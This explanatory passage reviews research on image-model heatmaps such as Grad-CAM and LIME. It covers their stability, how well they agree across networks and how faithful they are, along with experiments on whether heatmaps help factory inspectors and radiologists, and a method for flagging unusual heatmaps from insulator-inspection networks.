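One study used 1,367 pictures that 25 people had rated. It kept the weights of six pretrained image networks fixed and trained a small network on top of each to predict the average rating. The best two reached correlations of 0.62 and 0.63 with the ratings. Because people disagree with one another, even a perfect model could reach only about 0.82.

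The researchers repeated the training ten times for each network and compared the heatmaps. Grad-CAM's heatmaps were very similar across repeats, with average correlations of 0.99 for four networks and 0.78 and 0.85 for the other two. LIME's average correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.88. These figures are weaker evidence of stability than they seem, because only the small additional network changed between repeats.

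Agreement between different networks was much weaker. Grad-CAM's correlations were low to moderate, and LIME's were low. A third method, which masks square patches of three sizes, gave correlations near zero except between the two closely related VGG networks (0.35).

A stable heatmap also didn't mean that a network had learned the intended task. The two VGG networks had some of the most stable Grad-CAM heatmaps, but they predicted authenticity almost entirely through picture quality, which closely tracks people's authenticity ratings. Once the researchers removed the effect of quality, the correlation between the VGG predictions and the authenticity ratings was only 0.01 to 0.03. An engineer who retrains a fault detector and gets the same heatmap every time could likewise wrongly conclude that the detector is sound.

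The study didn't compare the heatmaps with labels or run deletion tests, so the disagreement could arise because the networks use different parts of the pictures or because the methods describe the networks badly. LIME's linear model explained only 43% to 60% of the variation in the networks' outputs on altered pictures, depending on the network, which is some evidence that LIME describes them badly. Re Depaolini and Hasson treat this fit as a condition for trusting LIME at all, and any engineer using LIME can check it without labels.

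### Inspectors who used heatmaps

Heatmaps can also improve people's decisions, which is a separate question from whether they are faithful. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland checked 200 pictures of circuit boards, 28 of which showed a defect. All the workers saw an AI system's quality score, and about half, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of suspected defects. The researchers repeated the experiment with 113 radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays.

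Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on good items and the accuracy on defective ones.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct AI outputs followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
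| Wrong AI outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Both groups made better decisions without taking longer. Much of the gain came from people no longer rejecting correct outputs. On the circuit boards, the AI system alone reached 95.6%. Workers who saw only its score did worse than this, and workers with heatmaps did slightly better.

The last row is less certain because, going by the published accuracy figures, the AI system was wrong on only five of the 200 circuit boards and five of the 50 X-rays. On those images, heatmaps helped the workers catch the AI's errors but seem to have made the radiologists somewhat more willing to accept them. Jin and colleagues warned about this second effect when they argued against judging heatmaps by plausibility.

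Senoner and colleagues don't report a test of faithfulness. They made heatmaps for the X-rays with two other algorithms and got similar results, but similar heatmaps can share the same error. A heatmap that located defects without reflecting how the AI system reached its score might have helped the workers just as much. The experiment therefore supports using heatmaps to point inspectors to defects, but not to check what a network has learned.

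### What a misplaced mark does

In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) controlled where the explanations marked a fault. Thirty volunteers looked for faulty bars in pictures of chocolate moulds. A simulated AI system told them whether each mould was faulty, and in half of the experiment a red box also marked the supposed fault. No network produced the boxes, so the study could not measure their faithfulness.

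The boxes lowered the overall error rate from 14.3% to 8.7% and the average response time from 1.9 to 1.6 seconds. But in 10% of the trials the AI system correctly reported a fault while the box marked an intact bar. In those trials the box made people more likely to miss the fault. Eye tracking showed that they spent less time searching the rest of the mould.

The box in these trials was implausible, since anyone could see that the marked bar was fine. It led some people to reject a correct alarm. The overall benefit also depends on how often the marks are wrong, so a factory would need to know that rate for its own detector before relying on the average benefit.

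Reviews of this research also reach cautious conclusions. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) concludes that the effect of heatmaps depends strongly on the task. It excluded studies of target detection because they did not separate the benefit of the heatmap from that of the AI system. Senoner and colleagues avoided this problem by showing all participants the same score. Haag (2025), in *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, combined the results of many experiments and found that people did better with explainable systems, but that the explanations were not the decisive reason.

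### Choosing which outputs to review

Operators can't study every heatmap when drones take thousands of pictures. In *Automated processing of eXplainable Artificial Intelligence outputs in deep learning models*, Floreale, Baraldi and colleagues (2025) therefore trained an anomaly detector on Grad-CAM heatmaps from networks that classify power-line insulators as healthy, broken or damaged by flashover (an electric arc across the surface). The detector flags heatmaps that look unlike those of correctly classified pictures. This resembles a plausibility test, except that it compares heatmaps with past ones rather than with an engineer's expectations.

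The team compared its method with flagging heatmaps that had a low faithfulness correlation. Its method had the higher average F1 in all four comparisons, for example 0.50 against 0.44 for flashover damage on one network. These differences are small compared with the variation between test sets. But in the flashover example, operators would have had to review 15% of the pictures with the team's method and 92% with the faithfulness score.

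Faithfulness is a poor guide to wrong outputs. If a network mistakes a reflection for damage, a heatmap that correctly marks the reflection as the basis for the classification gets a high faithfulness score, even though the classification is wrong.

Floreale and colleagues estimate that reviewing the flagged pictures would raise accuracy on the two fault classes by 6 to 10 percentage points. No operators took part, and they assumed that operators would correct every mistake they were shown. The most useful finding was a flashover fault that the network classified correctly while the heatmap highlighted an identification tag printed on the insulator. The network may have used the tag as a shortcut, which comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed. Covering the tag and running the network again would show whether the output depended on it.
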